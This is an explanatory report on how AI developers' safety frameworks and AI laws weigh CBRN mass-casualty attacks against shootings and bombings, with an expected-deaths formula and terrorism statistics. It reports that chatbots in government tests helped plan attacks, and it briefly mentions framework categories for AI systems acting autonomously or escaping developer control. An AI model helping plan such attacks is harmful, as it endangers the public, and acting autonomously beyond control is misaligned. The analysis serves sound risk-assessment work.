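# How AI misuse risk assessments weigh mass-casualty attacks against conventional attacks

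## The two kinds of attack and how a risk assessment is built

An AI misuse risk assessment estimates how much more harm people could do with an AI system than without it. Companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models run these assessments, as do government institutes and academic researchers. Assessments of violence against people have mostly covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, but the known attackers who turned to AI for help used guns, knives and explosives.

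Researchers disagree about whether AI companies are right to emphasize mass-casualty attacks. Heath (2026), in *Closing the Gap*, compared the risk frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that none lists terrorism as a separate risk area, although OpenAI's names terrorists among the people who might misuse CBRN knowledge. In *Overlooking the obvious*, published by Breaking Defense, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argued that the AI industry is guarding against the most dangerous attacks but neglecting the most probable ones, since terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with ordinary guns and bombs. The case for the current emphasis rests mainly on how many people a single attack could kill. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, chose to study deliberately caused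 epidemics partly because an epidemic could kill more than 100,000 people, which few other attacks could.

The record so far is short. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that tracks extremists' use of technology, has counted more than 30 public cases in which AI gave practical help in terrorism or mass violence, and it links them to more than 70 deaths, according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026). That figure doesn't show how many of the dead would have lived if the attackers had had no AI. Attempts range more widely than completed attacks. *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI* (Elgan, 2026) describes attempts to develop biological weapons, drawing on a misuse report by Anthropic.

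### Where the line between the two kinds runs

A *mass-casualty attack* here is one that uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and that assessors fear could kill hundreds to millions of people. Chemical weapons poison people, biological weapons spread disease or use toxins from living things, and radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. A *conventional attack* is one that uses firearms, blades, vehicles or explosives.

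These labels describe weapons and match the number of dead only loosely. The Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, a conventional attack, killed 168 people. The nerve gas that the Aum Shinrikyo cult released in the Tokyo subway the same year killed fewer than 20, and the anthrax letters posted in the United States in 2001 killed five. ProtectUK, a British police service, records no act of radiological or nuclear terrorism to date.

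Institutions differ on whether explosives belong on the list. Many include them and write CBRNE, as INTERPOL does in its counter-terrorism work. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre also covers all five in its *EU Glossary on Chemical, Biological, Radiological, Nuclear, and Explosive risks* (2022). One definition, in a collection of official definitions kept by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, limits the E to "certain high-yield explosives", which would include a very large bomb but exclude a small homemade one. ProtectUK leaves explosives out and uses CBRN.

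The difference affects what people believe the AI companies are doing. Heath describes the companies as working on CBRNE, which includes high-yield explosives. Brobst describes the same companies as working on CBRN and asks them to start taking conventional explosives as seriously. "Mass-casualty" has no settled meaning either. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reported that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested four chatbots in spring 2026. GAO tested two with a "mass-casualty" scenario that involved an explosive device and two with an attack on the electrical grid. In this report, explosives of any size are conventional, so the "mass-casualty" scenario is a conventional attack.

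### Threat model, uplift, counterfactual, safeguard

Assessors begin with a *threat model*, an account of who might attack, by what steps, and where AI could help. An example would be a person with a science degree and no accomplices who wants to start an epidemic. This person would have to choose a pathogen, obtain materials unnoticed and succeed at laboratory work, and AI would be most useful as a tutor in the laboratory. If the attacker were a state weapons programme instead, nearly every part of the assessment would change. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, points out that the term "threat model" presupposes an attacker, so it does not fit accidents or other unintended harms.

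*Uplift* is how much using AI increases an attacker's chance of success or the harm done. If 10 in 100 attackers succeed without AI and 12 in 100 succeed with it, the uplift is two percentage points. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three forms of uplift in computer crime: more attacks ("volume uplift"), a better chance that each one works ("efficacy uplift"), and the ability to attack larger or better defended victims ("target uplift").

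Any measure of uplift needs a *counterfactual*, meaning what the same attacker could have done without AI. Suppose a chatbot tells a would-be attacker the date of a public festival. The answer is useful to him, but the uplift is close to nil because a search engine would have given it just as quickly. The GAO tests showed that chatbots would help plan attacks, but did not measure the uplift. Investigators obtained attack plans that they judged largely viable, and Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over internet searches. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that GAO agreed a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside its remit.

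A *safeguard* is anything a developer does to keep a model from helping an attacker, such as training it to refuse requests for help with a weapon or closing the account of a user who keeps asking. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer might estimate how much safeguards reduce risk, using an invented pathogen threat. It assumes that a novice must put in at least two weeks of work before the effort counts as an attempt, and that AI changes the risk only by changing how much an attacker can achieve in a given time. Hired testers try to get past the safeguards, and the hours they need indicate how much the safeguards would slow a real attacker. The developer can then compare the expected harm without the model, with the model unprotected, and with the model as released. The difference between the last two is the reduction in expected harm due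 to the safeguards.

### The formula

Most developers' published rules do not calculate harm at all. They set a threshold for a dangerous capability, test for it, and apply safeguards if the model crosses it. Murray and colleagues object that such a procedure never measures the risk itself, so nobody can say by how much the safeguards reduce it or whether they suffice. Nor can anyone compare a threshold for biology with a threshold for bombs. For a comparison between kinds of attack, both need a common unit, and the simplest one is deaths:

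**Expected deaths from one method = A × s × p × d**

- *A* is the number of people who seriously attempt violence in a year.
- *s* is the share of them who choose the method.
- *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds.
- *d* is the number of deaths if it does.

Working the formula out twice, once with AI available and once without, and subtracting gives the *expected added deaths*.

Published models have the same structure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the result for a world without AI. Murray and colleagues count attackers and attempts per attacker separately, whereas the formula above assumes one attempt per attacker. Righetti's model of bioterrorism has six terms. The number of people with enough education and money, times the share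 who would try in a given year, corresponds to A × s. The chances of laboratory success, of getting past practical obstacles, and of a release growing into an epidemic are multiplied to give p, and d is the number of people who would then die.

AI could change all four terms. It could raise A by helping groups recruit, which Heath dates to at least 2023, or by strengthening the intent of someone already inclined to violence. It could lower A if a model's responses dissuade a user from violence or a developer alerts the police in time. For mass-casualty attacks, A is probably not the most important term. Klempner (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability* that lack of ability has limited such attacks more than lack of motive has.

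The share s changes when a method starts to look feasible. Righetti estimates that of the people willing to spend a month on a biological weapon, about a third would still be working on it after three months and about one in twelve after a year. This is plausibly because easier methods, such as conventional explosives, are available. Aum Shinrikyo gave up on biological agents after several failures and made nerve gas. An AI system that shortened the work would keep some of these people from switching. In Righetti's scenario with capable AI, the share who would try in a given year doubles among people without a doctorate in laboratory biology and stays the same among those who have one.

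Most testing of models bears on p, the probability that an attack succeeds. A mass-casualty attack usually requires a longer series of steps than a conventional one, and every step must succeed. In their model of cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues compute p for such a series by multiplying the chance of passing each step, given that the attacker has passed the ones before. A hypothetical attack with four steps and an even chance at each would succeed about 6% of the time. If AI raised the chance at one step to 80%, the whole attack would succeed 10% of the time; if it did the same at all four, 41%. A model that helps at only one step may therefore raise p very little, but the next model may raise it a great deal if it helps at the other steps too.

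Better planning can raise d by making the same type of attack deadlier. Brobst compares the San Bernardino shooting of 2015, which killed 14 people, with the Paris attacks of the same year, which killed 130, and attributes most of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics, which AI can assist with. The comparison is loose because the Paris attacks also involved more people, whom a chatbot does not provide. Several coordinated teams carried them out, while a married couple carried out the San Bernardino shooting.

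### An invented example

The following numbers are made up to illustrate the arithmetic. Let A be 1,000. Of these people, 99% choose a conventional attack, which kills five people when it succeeds, and AI raises the chance of success from 0.10 to 0.12. The remaining 1% choose a mass-casualty attack, and AI raises the chance of success from 0.001 to 0.002. The table shows the results if a successful mass-casualty attack kills 100,000 people (d = 100,000) and if it kills only 100 (d = 100).

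| | Conventional | Mass-casualty, d = 100,000 | Mass-casualty, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choosing the method (A × s) | 990 | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of success, without and with AI (p) | 0.10 and 0.12 | 0.001 and 0.002 | 0.001 and 0.002 |
| Deaths per successful attack (d) | 5 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Expected deaths per year without AI | 495 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Expected deaths per year with AI | 594 | 2,000 | 2 |
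| **Expected added deaths per year** | **99** | **1,000** | **1** |

The mass-casualty attack accounts for ten times as many added deaths as the conventional attack when d is 100,000, about a hundredth as many when d is 100, and the same number when d is 9,900. Nothing about AI differs between the last two columns, so an assessor could test a model perfectly and still not know which kind of attack deserves more effort.

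The expected figures also correspond to very different patterns of attacks. In the conventional column, AI raises the number of successful attacks from about 99 to 119 a year, an increase that would soon show up in crime statistics. In the 100,000-death column, AI shortens the average wait for a successful attack from a hundred years to fifty. A decade without one would be likely either way, so it would be very weak evidence about whether AI had changed anything.

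Small errors in p matter as much as large ones in d. If AI raised the chance of a successful mass-casualty attack from 0.001 to only 0.0011, the added deaths at 100,000 per attack would fall to 100, about the same as the conventional figure. If AI also drew people towards the harder method, so that 2% chose it instead of 1%, the added deaths from mass-casualty attacks would rise from 1,000 to 3,000, while those from conventional attacks would fall from 99 to 93.

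The ranking therefore depends on whichever number the assessor knows least about, and that number varies with the weapon. "Mass-casualty attack" covers everything from a gas release to a pandemic, which is why d can range so widely in the example. For deliberate epidemics alone, Righetti considers the number of deaths one of the better-supported terms because natural pandemics provide a record, though his range still runs from 100,000 to 10 million. He rates the evidence as low for how many people would try, how many would succeed in the laboratory, and how often a release would spread. He estimates 2,000 expected deaths a year from lone attackers, rising to 14,000 if AI reaches the capabilities he describes. The 90% ranges are 146 to 35,000 and 1,200 to 305,000, so each estimate falls inside the other's range. Anterola and colleagues applied their own version of the formula to biological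 attacks and concluded that the evidence was too weak to support a number.

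## Which attacks developers' frameworks and AI laws count

Before estimating how likely or how deadly an attack is, assessors have to decide whether to consider it. Developers and legislators mostly use two tests to decide this. The first is a list of weapon types, nearly always some or all of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The second is a severity floor, a number of deaths or an amount of damage below which a harm does not count as catastrophic. If an attack fails either test, assessors don't estimate its expected added deaths.

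In the invented example above, suppose that a mass-casualty attack kills 100 people. An assessor who considered only CBRN incidents with more than 50 deaths would count the one added death a year from mass-casualty attacks and leave out the 99 from conventional ones.

Companies set these tests in their frontier safety frameworks, which are their published rules on dangerous capabilities. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable (Raman, Madkour et al., *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Each company chose its own definition.

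### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has two frameworks with very different minimum thresholds for harm. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI says it set this threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with many lesser harms.

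OpenAI closely monitors a type of capability, which it then calls a "tracked category", if the capability creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- *Plausible*: someone can describe a causal path from the AI capability to severe harm.
- *Measurable*: tests exist, or OpenAI could build them, that closely follow the potential for that harm.
- *Severe*: at least one plausible threat model in the category ends in severe harm as defined above.
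- *Net new*: nobody could bring about the outcome with the tools of about 2021, at that scale, with that kind of attacker or at that cost.
- *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure could prevent it from running its course.

It is easy to describe how a chatbot might help plan a truck bombing that kills 150 people, and a developer could test for such help. Heath notes that Tech Against Terrorism announced a benchmark for terrorist misuse of AI in July 2026. The deaths would be immediate, but 150 is far below "thousands". The outcome also does not look new, because the Oklahoma City bombers killed 168 people in 1995 without AI.

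Conventional attacks could meet OpenAI's "net new" criterion, because it covers the kind of attacker as well as the scale. The Paris attacks of 2015 took several coordinated teams. If AI allowed two people to do the same, the outcome would be new in OpenAI's sense even though the number of dead was not. It would still fall short on severity. Very few conventional attacks have killed thousands of people. The clearest case is the attack of 11 September 2001, when hijackers used airliners as weapons and killed nearly 3,000. An advocate of including conventional attacks in the framework would need to explain plausibly how AI could let a much smaller or less capable group kill on that scale.

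The last criterion is also relevant to the combined effect of shootings and bombings. If AI caused 20 more successful attacks a year, as in the invented example, the total might eventually reach thousands of deaths, but police and developers would probably notice the rise and could respond before it did. An epidemic might not give them that chance. This is a reason to treat epidemics differently from conventional attacks, but only if someone is watching the statistics and could trace the change to AI.

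#### Small chemical attacks pass through the category

OpenAI applies the severity criterion to a category as a whole. Biological and chemical capabilities form one category, which qualifies for tracking if any plausible scenario within it meets the minimum severity. OpenAI then defines the category's thresholds by what a model can do, with no minimum number of deaths.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it meaningfully helps novices (people with a basic technical background) create known biological or chemical threats. Help with a chemical release that would kill 150 people can therefore contribute to a "High" rating, although the framework does not define 150 deaths as severe harm. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model rated "High". A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new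 threat, or can carry out the whole engineering process without a person. OpenAI then stops development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

In both documents, OpenAI compares what novices can do with a model's help to what they could have done with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021, before capable chatbots were widespread. A fixed baseline prevents a long series of slightly better models from each appearing to add almost nothing. But a model may get a high rating for help that a would-be attacker could already get from a competitor's product, because the comparison measures how much AI has changed the situation since 2021, not the smaller uplift from releasing one more model.

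The list is also narrower than "CBRN" suggests. The Preparedness Framework lists nuclear and radiological capabilities as a "research category", which OpenAI studies but has not judged to meet all five criteria. Within the biological and chemical category, OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because it considers the potential harm greater.

#### A floor of 50 deaths

OpenAI wrote the second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, to satisfy California's AI safety law and the European Union's Code of Practice. Its definition of severe harm includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's threshold is "thousands" of deaths, which is at least 40 times higher if "thousands" means 2,000 or more.

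The truck bomb is now well above the minimum, but the assessment still doesn't cover it. OpenAI lists four categories of risk: cyber offense, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. None covers a person who uses AI to plan a bombing. Loss of control includes conduct by an AI system acting on its own that would be murder or assault if a person did it. The framework could therefore cover a large killing by an autonomous system, whatever the weapon, but not the same killing by a person the system had advised.

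CBRN in this document includes nuclear and radiological weapons, but the dangerous capability thresholds still cover only biological and chemical ones. The company explains that much of the relevant nuclear knowledge is secret, so outsiders cannot fully study the risk, and that materials and equipment are hard to obtain.

OpenAI has kept both documents. When it published the newer one, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting that framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still using the framework the following month to classify its Astra model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from November, sets out safety reviews at each stage from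 training to release.

### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI

Anthropic describes the original idea of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as a series of if-then commitments, under which a model that passes a certain level of capability, for example in biology that could help create dangerous weapons, must have stricter safeguards. The company has revised the policy many times since 2023, and Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.3, in effect from 26 May 2026.

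Two thresholds concern weapons. CB-1 covers models that would significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical and biological weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, and its wording changed in version 3.3. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' terms, reproduces the new text in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The text comes from one of Anthropic's system cards, the documents in which a developer reports its tests of a new model.

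The earlier wording referred to help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under the new wording, a model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts whose skill is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons. A well-resourced team could then go from designing a weapon to using it without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls the change a clarification and says its earlier arguments that models had not reached the threshold would still hold. ConductAtlas points out that this is Anthropic's own judgment and that outside reviewers might disagree.

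CB-2 requires "potential for catastrophic harm" but doesn't specify a number of deaths. Most of the definition concerns whether the attacker could succeed, which is the term *p* in the formula. An epidemic that killed 100,000 people would clearly meet the harm requirement, but an assessor could argue either way about a chemical release that killed 150. Attacks with guns and ordinary bombs fall outside both thresholds, however many people they kill.

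In the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the CBRN threshold applies to a model that gives attackers with low or medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm at a "severe" scale. Additional expected harm is close to the quantity that the formula above calculates, but this framework also gives no figure for "severe", so readers cannot tell how much of this harm the company would accept.

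xAI comes nearest to including conventional attacks. In its framework the company names large-scale violence and terrorism among the misuses it wants to prevent, and it concentrates on events with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A truck bomb that killed 150 people would fit those words. But the tests of dangerous knowledge that xAI named in its 2025 version covered biology, chemistry and computer security, so a model's ability to help with a bombing could go unmeasured.

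### The laws in California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives "expert-level assistance" with a CBRN weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

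The floor counts serious injuries as well as deaths, so a conventional attack can reach it more easily than OpenAI's figure of 50 deaths suggests. The 2017 Las Vegas gunman killed about 60 people and wounded hundreds. But an AI system that had helped him plan would not have created a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because he used no CBRN weapon and the system would not have acted on its own. Lowering the floor to ten deaths would not change this, because such help would still not be on the law's list.

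The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. Even if legislators added firearms to the list, this exception would probably cover much of what a chatbot could tell a gunman, though it might not cover help with combining scattered information into a plan.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 set the minimum harm at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the Act, including its definition of catastrophic risk, close to California's law.

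The EU Code of Practice is a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must assess four named risks, the same four as in OpenAI's governance framework. For CBRN, the Code refers to help that significantly lowers the barriers for malicious people or increases the harm they could do, and it sets no minimum number of deaths. Neither the Code nor OpenAI's version of the Code's list includes high-yield explosives, although Heath writes that the Code covers CBRNE, where the E stands for them. If they were included, a large truck bomb might well qualify.

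Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four, including risks to public safety. A developer could decide that AI-assisted bombings are such a risk, but California's definition does not allow that.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it remains unclear what would count as a violation. A company that adds a commitment on conventional attacks to its framework therefore gives regulators something more to enforce.

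### Four attacks compared

The table applies these texts to four hypothetical attacks: a shooting that kills 10 people, a truck bomb and a chemical release that each kill 150, and an epidemic that kills 100,000. In every case, a person carries out the attack with substantial help from an AI system, and property damage is below the floor. "Yes" means an assessor following the text would have to consider that kind of help.

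| | Shooting, 10 dead | Truck bomb, 150 dead | Chemical release, 150 dead | Epidemic, 100,000 dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | No: not listed, below floor | No: not listed, below floor | Yes: below floor, but in a tracked category | Yes |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | No: not listed, below floor | No: above floor, but not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, CB-1 and CB-2 | No: not listed | No: not listed | Unclear: no number for "catastrophic" | Yes |
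| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | No: not listed | No: not listed | Unclear: no number for "severe" | Yes |
| xAI framework | No: below floor | Arguably: terrorism named, but no test for it | Yes | Yes |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act as amended | No: not listed | No: above floor, but not listed | Yes, if the help is expert-level | Yes, if the help is expert-level |
| EU Code of Practice | No: not among the four risks | Only if the developer adds it | Yes | Yes |

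All of the frameworks and laws include the epidemic and exclude the shooting. The chemical release and the truck bomb each kill 150 people and differ only in the weapon, but California's law and OpenAI's governance framework count only the chemical release as a catastrophe.

One defence of this is that developers are testing what a model can do, and the same knowledge might serve for a small chemical attack or a very large one. The 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, an industrial accident, killed thousands of people. A bomb small enough to fit in a truck could not kill as many people as the worst chemical release. On this view, the chemical release counts because it shows that a worse attack is possible, rather than because it kills 150 people.

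The argument is stronger for some weapons than for others. Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and a great deal of money, but its attack on the Tokyo subway killed fewer than 20 people. An assessor who weighs attacks by their potential severity should therefore ask how likely a chemical attacker is to come close to the worst case. A minimum of 50 deaths in a single incident is also hard to reconcile with the argument, because legislators who cared only about attacks that could kill thousands could have set it much higher.

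### Where terrorism and ordinary violence appear instead

Developers have rules about conventional violence, most of them outside their frontier safety frameworks. In August 2026, Heath found no separate risk area for terrorism in the frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Heath also compared the companies' system cards. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI lists extremism among the categories of content the model should refuse to produce. In its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports using extremism as a scenario for red-teaming, in which testers pose as hostile users. Heath found nothing similar in Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

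Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines extremism in these system cards, so readers cannot tell whether the tests concern propaganda, attack planning or both. Tests for forbidden content also differ from tests for a framework threshold, because they typically measure how often a model refuses or gives an unacceptable answer and do not measure uplift.

All three companies also prohibit terrorist activity in their usage policies, the rules that customers accept. Anthropic's autumn 2026 revision clarified its position on weapons development, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* A company can close the account of a customer who breaks its usage policy, whereas a framework threshold applies to the company itself, which may have to delay a release. No amount of help with ordinary bombs would trigger such a delay under OpenAI's or Anthropic's weapons thresholds.

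According to Heath, governments have left a similar gap. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, names criminal misuse as a risk area but does not name terrorism. The risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, does not mention terrorism either. A bill in Congress would require annual assessments of terrorists' use of generative AI for six years but would not require developers to test anything. The United Nations Office of Counter-Terrorism has published a guide with a template for assessing such risks, but the guide is voluntary and meant for people who work on preventing extremism.

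Heath wants regular red-teaming on terrorism, a shared channel for intelligence about terrorist misuse, and permanent staff in government institutes to work on the subject. He has a professional interest in red-teaming, since he founded a company that works with red-teaming results and consults as a red-teamer for OpenAI and Anthropic. But readers can easily check his central finding against the documents, and it is unflattering to his clients. He acknowledges that some terrorism scholars consider the threat overstated and terrorists' use of AI still experimental.

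Adding "terrorism" to the frameworks would still leave out some conventional violence, because terrorism is defined largely by motive, whereas CBRN is a list of weapons. A bioterrorist would fall under both, but a man who shoots his former colleagues over a grievance would fall under neither. To cover that shooting, a framework would need a category for serious violence in general or one that names firearms and explosives.

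### How precise the limits are

A developer with a severity floor still needs a *risk tolerance*, the highest combination of probability and severity that it will allow. For example, a company might decide that its models must not raise the yearly chance of an attack with more than 1,000 deaths by more than one in 10,000. None of the definitions quoted above includes such a probability.

Stelling and colleagues examined 12 companies' frameworks in December 2025, using 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%, so higher scores were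 achievable.

Most of the companies also scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already identified. They started from fixed categories such as CBRN and cyberattacks. A company that never looks beyond its list has no regular procedure for changing it in response to evidence of AI-assisted shootings or bombings. OpenAI is a partial exception because it says it reviews its tracked categories periodically and when it learns significant new information, but it would still apply its five criteria to any new category.

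The scores measure companies' written commitments, which the researchers caution may not match actual practice. All of the researchers worked at SaferAI, a research organisation, and three had helped write the standard on which they based their criteria. The study also predates February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its policy and introduced Risk Reports, which it says quantify risk across its deployed models. The headings in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) still describe the likelihood of harm from misaligned models in phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely".

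Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose a more explicit way to set limits. A developer would identify the types of harm, estimate how severe and how likely each is, and compare the result with a suitable base case to judge whether the increase in risk is minimal or substantial. It would then leave a safety margin for error and have people outside the company help decide what is intolerable. Raman and colleagues recommend adding qualitative judgments where numbers are weak, and aim for thresholds that are "good, not perfect".

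They also criticise the focus on catastrophic misuse of advanced capabilities, which they think can draw attention away from harms that current systems already cause. Their own list adds discrimination, toxic content and socioeconomic disruption to the familiar categories. Their definition of intolerable risk includes severe harm to public safety, so it could cover conventional attacks such as shootings and bombings, but they did not give these attacks a category, even though they set out to widen the scope.

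The Berkeley proposal is hard to apply to rare events. Raman and colleagues concede that estimates for novel catastrophes rest on debatable assumptions and may yield a very wide range instead of a clear threshold, as Righetti's estimates for bioterrorism did. That is one reason developers use capability as a stand-in for risk. Risk is easier to estimate for shootings and bombings, which happen often enough to leave a record of attempts, failures and deaths. A threshold based on estimated risk might therefore be easiest to set for these attacks, which most frameworks leave out.

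## How often each kind of attack happens and how many people it kills

An assessor who wants real numbers for the formula has to start with the *base rate* of each kind of attack, which is how often it has happened. Researchers can count thousands of shootings and bombings a year, but they have only a few hundred attacks with CBRN weapons to count over half a century, and no terrorist group has ever started a pandemic.

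### Terrorism deaths and the weapons used

The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) reports that 2,944 terrorist attacks killed 5,582 people in 2025, or just under two people per attack. That was the lowest annual death toll since the series began in 2007. The highest was 10,882, in 2015, and the 19-year average is about 8,400.

About 99% of these deaths in 2025 occurred in countries in conflict, and about 70% occurred in Pakistan, Burkina Faso, Nigeria, Niger and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. JNIM, a West African jihadist coalition and the second-deadliest group, killed most of its victims in attacks on soldiers. In Western countries terrorists killed 57 people, including 15 at Bondi Beach in Sydney and 14 in New Orleans. An assessor who expects AI to help mainly lone plotters in peaceful countries should therefore start from dozens of deaths a year,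 or from thousands if they expect it to help insurgent armies as well.

In its descriptions of the 20 deadliest attacks of 2025, the Institute mentions guns, blades, fire and a suicide car bomb, but no CBRN weapon. Of the attacks by Islamic State, the deadliest group, 78% were armed assaults and nearly 16% were bombings.

Tin, Margus and Ciottone (2021), in *Half-a-Century of Terrorist Attacks*, sorted 168,003 attacks from 1970 to 2019 by weapon, using the University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database. Attackers used explosives in about 49% of the attacks and firearms in 27%, and these weapons caused 67% of the 339,435 deaths. They used chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons in 0.2% of the attacks, or roughly 340 in 50 years.

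That 0.2% differs from *s*, the share of would-be attackers who choose a method, because the database covers only attacks and *s* also includes people who chose a biological weapon but never got as far as using it. If CBRN plots fail early more often than bomb plots do, the true share is higher than 0.2%.

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, used a different database, which covers 1968 to mid-2006. They counted only the 10,878 attacks that killed or injured at least one person. The table gives their results by weapon. "Casualties" means the dead and the injured together.

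| Weapon | Attacks | Average casualties | Most casualties in one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 4,869 | 18.9 | 5,213 |
| Firearms | 4,603 | 4.1 | 1,058 |
| Knives | 254 | 2.4 | 107 |
| Fire | 133 | 16.8 | 1,200 |
| Chemical or biological | 19 | 274.1 | 5,012 |
| Other or unknown, including 11 September 2001 | 1,000 | 9.3 | 5,010 |

Databases of attacks are a poor guide to *p*, the chance that an attempt succeeds, because plots that fail early often go unrecorded. The Institute for Economics & Peace reports that between 2022 and 2025, security services foiled 68% of terrorist plots that involved only adults and 97% of those that involved a minor. About a third of the adult plots went ahead, but this figure leaves out plots that people dropped before anyone noticed, so the real chance of success is probably lower. There are too few chemical and biological plots for a similar percentage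 to be reliable.

### What the totals leave out

All these totals depend on how terrorism is defined. According to Our World in Data's *Share of deaths from terrorism* (2023), the Global Terrorism Database covers politically or ideologically motivated attacks by non-state actors. It includes arson against 5G phone masts by people who believe conspiracy theories about them, but excludes state violence, lawful warfare, crime for profit, personal disputes and most US school shootings.

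The Index excludes violence by governments, so deaths can drop out of its count when an armed group takes power. In 2025 Afghanistan left the Index's ten most affected countries for the first time. Terrorist activity there has declined, but some of the improvement may be because the Taliban are now the government and their violence is no longer counted.

Death counts for the United States depend heavily on which motives are included. By the Index's count, terrorists killed 28 people there in 2025, the most since 2019, and one person in 2024, so the total for 2023 and 2024 together must be below 30. START, the Maryland centre that maintains the Global Terrorism Database, also tracks "targeted violence" in the United States, a wider category. Its *T2V Weapon Brief* (2025) gives 291 deaths, including attackers, in firearm attacks alone between January 2023 and July 2024. That is about ten times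 as many deaths in a shorter period, probably mostly because the definition is wider.

Worldwide, terrorists use explosives more often than guns, but in START's American data, firearms caused 87% of victims' deaths. Attacks with sharp objects in that data killed 19 people, and attacks with vehicles killed 18.

The wider count is usually better for assessing AI misuse, because a chatbot's help with a shooting is equally dangerous whatever the gunman's motive. Adding every murder for money or in a private quarrel would make the total far larger still, but many of those killings involve no planning that AI could assist.

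### Tokyo, the anthrax letters and groups with money

Almost every discussion of CBRN terrorism includes Aum Shinrikyo's release of the nerve agent sarin in Tokyo on 20 March 1995 and the American anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people.

The Tokyo attack killed fewer than 20 people, but casualty figures that include the injured are more than 250 times higher. Clauset and Young write in *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism* that the attack "injured or killed over 5000", which could be mistaken for a death toll. The 5,012 casualties in the table above are also from Tokyo. Clauset and colleagues warn that this number is too high, and they misdate the attack to 1998, so the count of the injured is doubtful.

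A car bomb in Nairobi in 1998 killed or injured 5,213 people, slightly more than the Tokyo attack. About 213 of them died, more than ten times as many as in Tokyo. The two attacks would therefore rank about equally by total casualties, but the bomb would rank far higher by deaths.

The Tokyo attack also accounts for 96% of the casualties from the 19 attacks in the chemical and biological row of the table. Without it, the average falls from 274 casualties per attack to about 11, which is lower than the average for explosives. Tin and colleagues report that chemical attacks injured about 50 people on average and biological attacks about 29, compared with three for terrorist attacks in general. They infer that chemical and biological attacks have an extremely high potential for mass casualties. That may be true, but one or two very large incidents can produce averages this high, and these are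 averages of injuries rather than deaths.

Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained chemists, but it failed with biological agents, and its nerve gas was less deadly than the attacks that assessors of mass-casualty risk fear. Money can buy equipment and hire graduates, but these are enough for only some of the steps in such an attack.

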